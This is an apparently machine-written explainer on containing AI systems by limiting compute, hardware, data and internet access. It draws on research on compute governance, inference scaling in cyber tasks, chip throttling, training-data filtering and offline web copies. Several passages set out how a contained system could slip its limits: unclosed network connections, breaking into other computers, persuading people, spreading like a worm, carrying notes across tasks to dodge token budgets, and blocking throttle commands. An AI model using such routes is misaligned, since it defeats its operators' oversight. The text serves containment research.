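# Containing an AI system by restricting its compute, data and hardware

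## What does an AI system need from outside, and what is a cut-off meant to achieve?

An AI system consists of a trained model and the software and machines that run it. It needs chips to perform its arithmetic, electricity to power the chips, people and networks to supply the material it works on, and someone to replace worn-out hardware. Restricting those supplies is one way to keep control of a system while still getting some use out of it. A *contained deployment* is an AI system that does useful work while its operators limit what it can access and which resources it can use.

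An AI system's *inputs* are the things it needs from outside itself: computing power (*compute*), data, and hardware, including replacement parts. Compute and hardware overlap, because chips provide the compute, but they change at different speeds. Compute is the work the chips do for the system at a given moment, and an operator can withdraw it by giving the chips another job. Hardware is the stock of machines, which grows or shrinks over months and years. Lists of what AI depends on usually also include algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and runs. A deployed system already has the algorithms it runs on, so nobody can cut those off from outside.

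### Making a model and running it

*Training* is the computation that produces a model, and *inference* is the computation that runs the finished model. Engineers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. By a standard rule of thumb for language models, which *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) applies to its own experiments, running a model with N parameters over D tokens takes 2ND FLOP, and training it on them takes 6ND. Parameters are the adjustable values that training sets, and a token is a word or part of a word. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters used. The 2 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training takes three times as much computation because it must also run backwards through the model to work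 out how each parameter should change.

A model with N parameters takes 2N FLOP to produce one token and 6ND FLOP to train on D tokens, so training takes as much compute as producing about 3D tokens. Training sets run to trillions of tokens. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of small language models, puts one training schedule of 7.7 trillion tokens at about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while one of the models in its comparison needs 6.3 × 10⁹ FLOP per token to run. With figures of that size, a model would have to produce tens of trillions of tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it.

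A trained model can run without the cluster or the data used to train it. It needs enough fast memory to hold its parameters, which for the largest models means more than one chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that a single copy of a trained model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, and serving it to the public typically takes tens of thousands.

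Across the whole industry, however, inference uses more compute than training. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload, and one of 80 to 90% from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Each copy of a system takes little compute to run, but serving so many users takes a great many copies. A system under a compute limit therefore needs little compute to keep running but a lot to run widely.

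### From the chip designer to the power socket

An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Large American companies, led by Nvidia and including AMD and Broadcom, do most of the design work, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Factories called fabs then use light to print the designs onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Only the Dutch company ASML builds them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), AI chip production depends on fewer than 20 fabs worldwide.

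A fast processor is wasted if it has to wait for data, so manufacturers stack several memory dies, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside it. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) ranks memory capacity and packaging as no less important than the processor. Server makers mount the finished units on boards, typically eight to a machine, and data centres supply racks of these machines with networking, cooling and power. The need for hardware then continues on a smaller scale, because fans, power supplies, cables, memory and whole chips fail and technicians replace them.

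Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected market shares for most of these links.

| Link | Main suppliers (2025 shares, Akimitsu) | When a running system would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | When it needs a new generation of chips |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Years later, through a shortage of new chips |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | When it grows, or when its own chips fail |
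| HBM | Three firms, the largest with about 57% | When it grows, or when its own chips fail |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC of Taiwan, about 90% | When it grows, or when its own chips fail |
| Spare parts | Server makers and stores on site | At the first failure that the stores cannot cover |
| Cloud data centres | Three firms, 63% | At once, if it runs on rented machines |
| Electricity | Many generators | At once, or when backup power runs out |

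The most concentrated markets in the AI supply chain are those furthest from the running system. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a market with a single supplier. American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography about 10,000. But if ASML, which supplies the EUV machines, stopped shipping, every model now in operation would keep running. Electricity supply has no comparable monopoly, but whoever controls the power switch at the site can stop a system in seconds. Governments therefore have the most control over inputs whose loss acts slowly and mainly limits growth, while operators have the most control over inputs whose loss takes effect immediately.

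An AI system needs the existing electricity supply to run from day to day, and new supply determines how far it can expand. A typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years for a connection to the grid.

Akimitsu also works out how cutting the supply of an upstream material affects production. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ per cent. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in tiny amounts, has a θ close to zero, so even a steep price rise barely alters the cost of a chip, and taxing or surcharging such an input would restrain very little. The threat lies in losing the material altogether, because the chips cannot be made without it. Both a price rise and a total loss of supply affect only chips that have not yet been made.

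### Four aims

People who want to deny an AI system its inputs have different goals, and a measure that achieves one goal may not help achieve another.

The most ambitious aim is to limit how capable AI systems become. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a plan to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models would stay in use, including some trained with more compute than the ban allows, such as DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ceiling would therefore limit only new models, since a finished model's abilities are stored in its parameters. It would also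 become less effective over time, because better algorithms and data produce more capability from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well.

A second aim is to limit how fast a system works and how many copies of it run. Restricting compute is the natural way to do this, since a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. The compute a deployment needs is roughly the size of the model multiplied by the number of copies, so an operator with a fixed set of chips who wants more copies must accept slower ones or a smaller model. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. That is less than the few dozen chips Sastry and colleagues had in mind for one copy, but a capable model might still fit because,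 as Sastry and colleagues point out, engineers can often compress a large model to run on less powerful hardware.

To stop a system from growing, the operator only has to refuse it more machines, and it keeps the ones it has. Useful work continues, so this is the easiest restriction to tolerate, but the system's present abilities don't change. If the operator also withholds spare parts, the number of working machines falls as they fail.

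The last aim is to give people time to respond. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause on its own might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the US and China without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They want the full agreement to hold for as long as it takes to solve the safety problems, potentially decades. These estimates concern a race between developers and are little help in judging how much delay is needed when a single system misbehaves. In that case a few hours might be enough, if staff can use them to notice the trouble, work out what is going on and shut the system down.

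Sources differ on whether delay is worthwhile if it solves nothing by itself. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, presents the sceptical argument that such controls merely stall a very capable system while someone else's unrestrained system overtakes it. The guide also allows that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled system might help people reach a more stable position. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours delay and holds that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but it lists among the drawbacks a build-up of unused progress that later arrives all at once.

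### From stunting to compute governance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named the idea of restricting an AI's inputs "stunting" and listed it among the ways to limit what an AI can do, as distinct from shaping what it wants. A summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives as examples slow hardware, a smaller memory and a restriction on the kind of data the system can process. A related method, "boxing", narrows the channels through which a system can act or communicate, for instance by leaving it only a text terminal. Cutting an internet connection is partly boxing and partly stunting, because the connection is both a channel and a source of data.

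Bostrom, discussing machines that did not exist in 2014, did not think stunting them would be easy. A system has to be stunted enough that it cannot overcome its handicap, but not so much that it becomes dull software nobody wants. Withholding data is also difficult, because even a collection of facts about nothing but peptide chemistry may contain implied or circumstantial facts that the operators never noticed, or bear on other fields in ways they do not understand. A sufficiently intelligent system might also work out a good deal more by reasoning alone. Brian Clegg, in a review that *Superintelligence 13* quotes, thought Bostrom had neglected the simple remedies, such as shutting down the power station that feeds such a machine.

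A decade later Sastry and colleagues made a more practical case, addressed mainly to governments. They compared the inputs to AI development and picked out compute as the one that authorities could control, because of four properties:

- It is *detectable*. Large-scale AI work needs big buildings and a great deal of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
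- It is *excludable*. Whoever has a chip in their possession can keep others from using it, if need be by pulling out the plug, and can throw out an intruder once they notice one.
- It is *quantifiable*. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- Its *supply chain is concentrated*, as the market shares above show.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four criteria. They rated data low on detectability and concentration of supply, and algorithms low on detectability and middling on the rest. The underlying problem is that once someone has published a dataset or a method, others can easily copy it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Haydn Belfield, one of the report's lead authors, said in *Artificial intelligence*, the University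 of Cambridge's press statement on the report, that "data and algorithms are intangible and difficult to control." Several of the report's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which would itself be subject to such controls, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion on that account healthy in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*.

The four properties apply to compute in bulk. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that individual copies of a model need so little compute that finding the computers they run on is extremely difficult. An eight-chip server of the H100 generation draws 10.2 kilowatts, so three dozen chips draw about 46, roughly as much as a few dozen American households and too little for a satellite to pick out. Sastry and colleagues also rated a trained model itself low for detectability and only medium for excludability. Excludability therefore carries over best to a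 contained deployment, as long as the system stays on machines that its operators hold. If a copy gets out, the operators would most need detectability, which is weakest in that situation.

### One system, a company, a country

A restriction on inputs can target a single AI system, a company that builds or uses AI, or a country. Most experience with such restrictions comes from countries, above all China, which has been under American export controls on advanced chips since 2022. That experience applies only partly to a single system.

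A country under restriction can build up its own industry, prepare for controls in advance and retaliate, all of which takes money, diplomacy and, above all, years. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, China has large capacity in older types of chip, in assembly and testing and in cloud services, and its equipment industry is developing fast, though it remains constrained in several advanced segments. Sastry and colleagues mention reports that China stockpiled chipmaking equipment and materials before controls it expected, and by 2023 Huawei was selling phones with an advanced chip made in China. China also produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024.

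A company has money and contracts but seldom its own chip factory, so it buys or rents chips from suppliers that can refuse. Sastry and colleagues note that even without any restriction, firms with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders of compute.

A contained AI system has no factories and does not have years to adapt. It has only the resources its operators allot to it and whatever else it can reach, perhaps through a network connection they forgot to close, by breaking into other computers, or by persuading a person to help. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered the possibility that future models might spread through networks like a computer worm. A single system seems far easier to cut off than China because it has so little of its own, but it also needs only a few dozen chips, where a national industry needs hundreds of thousands, and unlike a country it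 can run as a complete copy somewhere else. Export controls show how chips leak through dealers and across borders over months, but they are almost no guide to how a program behaves in the hour after its operators cut its resources.

Success also means something different in the two cases. Heim and colleagues observe that efficiency gains let more people reach any given level of capability, while the most capable models stay with the few who can afford the most compute, at least as long as larger scale keeps improving capability. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can accept this, because it only needs to keep its lead. The operators of a contained system have no lead to protect, so what matters to them is whether the system can do serious harm with the inputs it can actually get.

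## How much does a cap on computing power limit a running system?

Limiting a system's chips also limits how much text it can produce. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters runs on a server with eight chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of an H100. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Servers rarely come close to their rated speed. At 30% of it, the eight chips together perform 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, enough for 12,000 tokens a second. If a *worker* is one stream of text devoted to one task, the server could run 240 workers at 50 tokens a second each, several times faster than a person reads. All 240 would share a single set of parameters in the server's memory. Over a day the server would produce about a billion tokens.

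### Memory is often the tighter limit

This estimate counts only arithmetic, and a chip also has to fetch data from its memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, written at the research institute Epoch AI, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which one chip handles short texts:

time per token = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, B the bytes the chip can read from memory per second, b the number of workers the chip serves together, and C the chip's speed in FLOP/s. The first term is the time to read the parameters, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two. The chip reads the parameters once for all the workers, which is why operators like to run many workers together.

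A lone worker would get at most about 130 tokens a second, far fewer than 12,000, because the chips must read all the model's parameters for each token. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes. Eight H100s can together read about 27 terabytes a second, so each token takes at least 7.5 milliseconds. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), a model writing an answer performs only about two operations for each byte of parameters it reads. An H100 could perform about 300 in that time, so most of its arithmetic units stand idle. When the model reads a prompt, arithmetic is the limit instead, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and reuses each parameter many times once it has fetched it.

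Running more workers together solves only part of the problem. Each worker has its own record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, and the chip must read that record again for every new token. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, memory speed limits this step however many workers share the chip. The caches also take up memory, about a third of a megabyte per token of text in a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, of which the parameters in the example take 200. A worker 100,000 tokens into a task needs about 33 gigabytes, so only 13 such workers would fit. Newer designs store the cache more compactly, but the figure of 240 workers still applies only to short tasks.

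A cap that counts only FLOP/s can be a poor measure of what a set of machines can do. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) identifies memory and latency as the main bottlenecks in running large language models, and recommends improving those instead of adding arithmetic capacity. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* proposes a chip with less compute and more memory capacity. Such a chip would rate low under a FLOP/s cap but could still run a large model well.

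### Fewer chips, the same answers

With four of the eight chips removed, the server produces 6,000 tokens a second. The operator can run 120 workers at the old speed or 240 at half speed. At half speed, a task that requires writing a million tokens takes 11 hours instead of five and a half. Each answer is as good as before, because the model does the same calculations with the same parameters. Quality suffers only when the remaining chips cannot hold the model. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory, too little for 200 gigabytes of parameters, so the operator would have to compress the model or switch to a smaller one.

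Some operators who lost half their chips would lose less than half their output. Spreading a model over more chips speeds up each worker, but the chips have to exchange partial results in every layer, and the delay grows with the number of chips. Past a certain point, adding chips makes each worker slower. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, an operator who runs a large AI model at its fastest possible speed uses about three times as much chip time per token as one who minimizes chip time. The faster operator could give up two thirds of the chips and still produce the same number of tokens by running more workers, each at a lower speed.

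### Where more computing gives better answers

A system can also spend more tokens on each task, by reasoning for longer or by trying again after a failure. Its results then depend on its token budget, which a cap on chips limits only indirectly. With half the chips, the system can still spend 30 million tokens on a problem if it has twice as long, so quality drops only if there is a deadline, a queue of other work or an explicit limit on tokens per task.

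In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much the budget matters. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks with budgets far above the usual ones. When a run exceeded the amount of text a model can handle at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The models could submit an answer up to 999 times. Token counts included both what the models read and what they wrote.

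| Tasks | Budget raised from | to | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from submitting again | Gain from ten shorter runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
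| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems. The gains in software work are small partly because the starting token limit was already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this and related research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software sets by about 25%. On the medical questions, however, every model's performance had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

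McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, so the gains from repeated submission help a real user only if something can pick out the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the software showed the model after each try whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Many practical jobs provide that feedback automatically, because the model can see whether a program runs or a break-in works.

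Attacks on computer systems are among the tasks where the token budget matters most. *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a task a leading model can complete 80% of the time in AISI's set of short cyber exercises, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is uncertain, because AISI had written in May 2026 that success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high to calculate this length. A harder exercise, *The Last Ones*, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI now estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%,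 with no sign of levelling off.

A modest cut in a system's token budget does little to limit it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent, so each halving of the budget lowers the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On those figures, halving the larger budget would lower the success rate by about 5 points, and getting it back down to 5% would mean cutting the budget by a factor of 25.

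Extra tokens cannot make up for every weakness in a model. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published scores across many models and found that performance eventually stops rising with more tokens, though newer models can use more before that happens. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that a model trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300. He estimates that, in general, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times the running compute to perform as well, although the token counts in this example differ by a factor of only 14. Performance levels off less on AISI's cyber tasks, perhaps because an attacker can keep testing what works. An operator can therefore restrict difficult work more by combining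 a smaller model with a token limit than by using either one alone.

### A price limit on unsolved mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test in which Epoch AI set the computing budget in dollars. The test used 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled as of August 2026. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, an offline library of mathematics papers and no internet connection. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models tested solved none.

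Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts with Astra, which brought the total to five of 68 problems solved. All attempts together used over $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The extra attempts had larger budgets, but Epoch AI also varied the software around the model and tried some problems more often than others, so the improvement can't be credited to spending alone. Epoch AI warns against treating the result as a score.

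A strict $300 limit would have blocked every solution to three of the five problems Astra solved. It solved the other two in all ten attempts at them, for between $47 and $271 each time. Of the three that cost more, it solved one in two out of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384, and the others once in three attempts each, for $363 and $617. A larger budget did not guarantee a solution, though. Epoch AI completed another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems without a solution.

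A billing mistake produced a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI's software charged Astra at an older model's prices, about half the true ones, so the benchmark attempts that ran out of money had actually cost $545 to $572. In that run, with the same set-up and one attempt per problem, Astra solved three conjectures, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the third because it had cost $405. Nearly doubling the budget therefore produced one more solution out of 68, although the model might have paced itself differently if its spending display had been correct. The failures also don't show which problems are beyond AI, because by 29 October 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

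### Slowing a chip while it runs

An operator may not want a permanent cap, which slows work all the time, when the danger is only occasional. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two Princeton University colleagues studied controls that would slow an AI chip on command. They tried ten ways of restricting the memory system or clocks of a simulated Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, and chose four. These act on two stores of data inside the chip, the L2 cache, which all the processor's cores share, and the shared memory inside each core. The table shows how much speed the chip loses when a control cuts the resource it restricts to one eighth of normal or, for the delay, makes the wait eight times as long as normal. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

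| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block most of the L2 cache from taking new data | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay each request to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Limit how often the L2 cache replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Let fewer requests into shared memory at once | 63% | 17% | None |

Reading and writing slow down for different reasons because they use memory differently. While a model reads a prompt, the chip often reuses data in the cache, so a smaller cache forces it to fetch more from the slower main memory. A memory delay has less effect in this phase because the chip has plenty of other work to do while it waits. While the model writes, the chip reuses little of the cached data, so a smaller cache matters less. It also has little other work to do, so a memory delay slows it by almost the full amount.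 Slowing the whole system takes at least two controls, one for each phase.

The extra circuitry is tiny for a data-centre chip. Each control switches in one clock cycle, and in the prompt-reading tests the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. Ma and Forzani put the longest of these at about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second, 80,000 cycles take less than 60 microseconds. They also ran six programs unrelated to language models, for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing. With these controls, most of the programs slowed down far less than the AI work did, whereas switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything.

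These results come from simulation, and the design would help only on chips that manufacturers build with the controls inside. Today's chips can already lower their clock speed to save power. Ma and Forzani consider this a cruder alternative because it affects all kinds of work.

The design also doesn't solve the hardest part, which is detecting that the system is misbehaving. Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip, which would depend on advances in reading a model's internal workings, or a cryptographically signed command from a trusted authority. They assume that neither the AI system nor a human attacker can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access, and that no software can reach the controls. Under those assumptions, a system could not switch the throttle off. But an attacker could still block a signed command from reaching the chip, which would then keep running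 at full speed.

### What still fits under a cap

Cutting a system's computing power by 80% leaves it with a fifth of its speed. In the earlier example, the 240 workers would drop to 48, or all 240 would keep running at 10 tokens a second each. Ma and Forzani expect a throttled system either to do the same work more slowly or to switch to a weaker model to keep up its pace. The delay is useful if people use it to investigate and the system has no access to other chips, including rented ones.

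Some harmful acts need so little computation that slowing the system down doesn't prevent them. A command that deletes a company's backups, or a message that passes on a password, may take only a few dozen tokens, which a throttled system can write in seconds. A cap tight enough to prevent such acts would also prevent all useful work. Protection against them has to come from limiting what the system is allowed to access.

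Larger operations can also be cheap. AISI's cyber runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The eight-chip server could produce 30 million tokens, the fewest any model needed for *The Last Ones*, in about 42 minutes. Long tasks fill the memory and might cut the server's output to a tenth of that rate, but it could still finish three such runs a day. If it were also throttled by 80%, each run would take about a day and a half. A small machine is also enough for high-volume abuse. The same server could write a million personalised messages of 500 tokens each in under twelve hours.

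A cap on chips reduces useful and harmful work by about the same proportion, because the chips do the same arithmetic for both. A token limit on each task can be more selective. According to *More compute, more capability*, an AI system uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only for software and cyber tasks. Still, an operator who allows 100,000 tokens per task could expect to keep most question-answering, including medical questions, and to lose most jobs that would take a person an hour or more. That limit would suit a help desk, but a company that wants an AI system to write its software would lose much of the work it wanted the system to do.

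Such a limit also has to cover linked tasks. McFadyen and colleagues kept their runs going by replacing old text with summaries. A system that can leave notes for its next task can similarly spread one project across many small budgets. To prevent this, the operator would have to clear the notes or count the whole series as one task.

The limit also needs to come down as models improve. On the corporate network attack, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same number of tokens.

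## What do limits on data and internet access hold back?

A limit on data can target a single subject, whereas a cap on chips slows useful and harmful work alike. For example, an AI system in a hospital needs to know a great deal about treating infections but nothing about making a virus spread faster. Its developer chooses the training text, its operator decides what the finished system can look up, and laboratories and public archives decide who may download their sensitive datasets. If only the developer leaves out a fact, the system can still find it through a web search. Even if the operator also withholds it, the fact can still reach somebody else's model through an open archive.

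### Leaving a subject out of training

Developers often deal with dangerous knowledge after training, by teaching the finished model to refuse certain questions. The knowledge stays in the parameters, and anyone who can change them can usually recover it by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little further on chosen text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that earlier safeguards of this kind failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once. They tested keeping the dangerous material out of the training data instead, so that there is nothing to recover.

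Researchers mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and AISI trained several models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered versions of the data left out *dual-use* biology, which is knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and let through any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of the documents passed. A small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then labeled each of the rest as hazardous or not. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught. This was about one document in twelve, and included a good deal of harmless science.

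To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice biology questions that experts treat as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A model that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a second test, they hid the choices and measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models also scored lower than the unfiltered model when the choices were visible, though the difference was smaller. Their scores on 53 subjects outside biology, and on tests of common sense and reading, did not decline overall.

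O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The table compares the filtered models with models protected by *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
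|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Model answers poorly | Model answers poorly |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text | Model still answers poorly | Safeguard soon fails |
| Fine-tuning on the missing biology | Model largely resists for 10,000 steps | Safeguard fails far sooner |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Model answers well | Model answers poorly |
| Fine-tuning, then a passage in the prompt | Model answers well | Model answers well |

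The fine-tuning attack was longer than any that O'Brien and colleagues could find in comparable tests, but it used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Someone with more text and more chips could go further, and could eventually train the model again. Even so, the result matters most for *open-weight* models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developers can't control what people do to them afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, using hazardous papers that another model had rewritten to include errors. This added no protection and often raised the scores, perhaps because even wrong papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

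Filtering failed completely when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions, each drawn from the abstract of a biology paper, that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstract, the filtered models did about as well as one would expect of an ordinary model, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to understand text in the prompt.

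### Smaller effects and larger models

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. It answered 30.8% of hazardous questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered model. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 points of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, which is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it is. Because the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing, the experiment is a poor guide to how much filtering would lower the score of a model that would otherwise do well on these questions. Scores in general knowledge, chemistry and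 biology, mathematics, programming and prose did not drop significantly.

Choosing the filter was difficult. Chen and colleagues first tested their classifiers on artificial documents, and the most accurate was a large model with written instructions on what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it only to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. This combination slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions, and they suspect the reason is that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether a filter works. A developer who later discovers a new danger has to train again from scratch, and an operator who only rents or downloads a model cannot use this method.

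A more recent approach removes words and fragments instead of whole documents, so a textbook can lose one passage and keep the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this loses less useful knowledge for the same reduction in unwanted knowledge, and that it works better as models get larger. But the largest models tested had about 7 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading model, and the paper raises the possibility that the trend reverses. A large enough model might pick up a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful placed in its prompt. The paper also calls filtering a blunt instrument, because the classifier flags text on a related subject, while the ideal filter would remove only the text that makes a model more dangerous.

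Evidence from the largest models is scarce, partly because companies keep their training data secret. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the big developers "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight model. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including OpenAI, had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters that removed personal information and adult content, and leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work.

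For a contained deployment, leaving out research on how an AI system could deceive people, sabotage work or cheat on its tasks may matter more than leaving out biology. Chen and colleagues suggest removing such papers from the training data but have not tried it. The filter might run into the problem Bostrom foresaw with implied facts, since a model trained to write software learns about weaknesses in computers from ordinary programming text.

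### Working from a stored copy of the web

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if it reads it later, so filtering works only while the operator also limits what the model can read. The simplest way to do this is to replace the live web with a stored copy. The operator downloads pages in advance and builds a search index for them. When the system runs a search or follows a link, it receives the stored page, and no request goes to the outside world.

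A stored copy also lets the system read websites without being able to act through them. On the live web, a system that can open any page can also submit forms, place orders and post messages. Even a search query sends information to the search company.

OpenAI cut off live internet access for training its most advanced models in October 2026, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It built what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". This contains a "vast set of indexed and cached web content", as quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, which OpenAI supplements with simulated internet environments, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a live connection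 is useful for teaching models to browse, but considered the risk to outside systems too great until safeguards improve.

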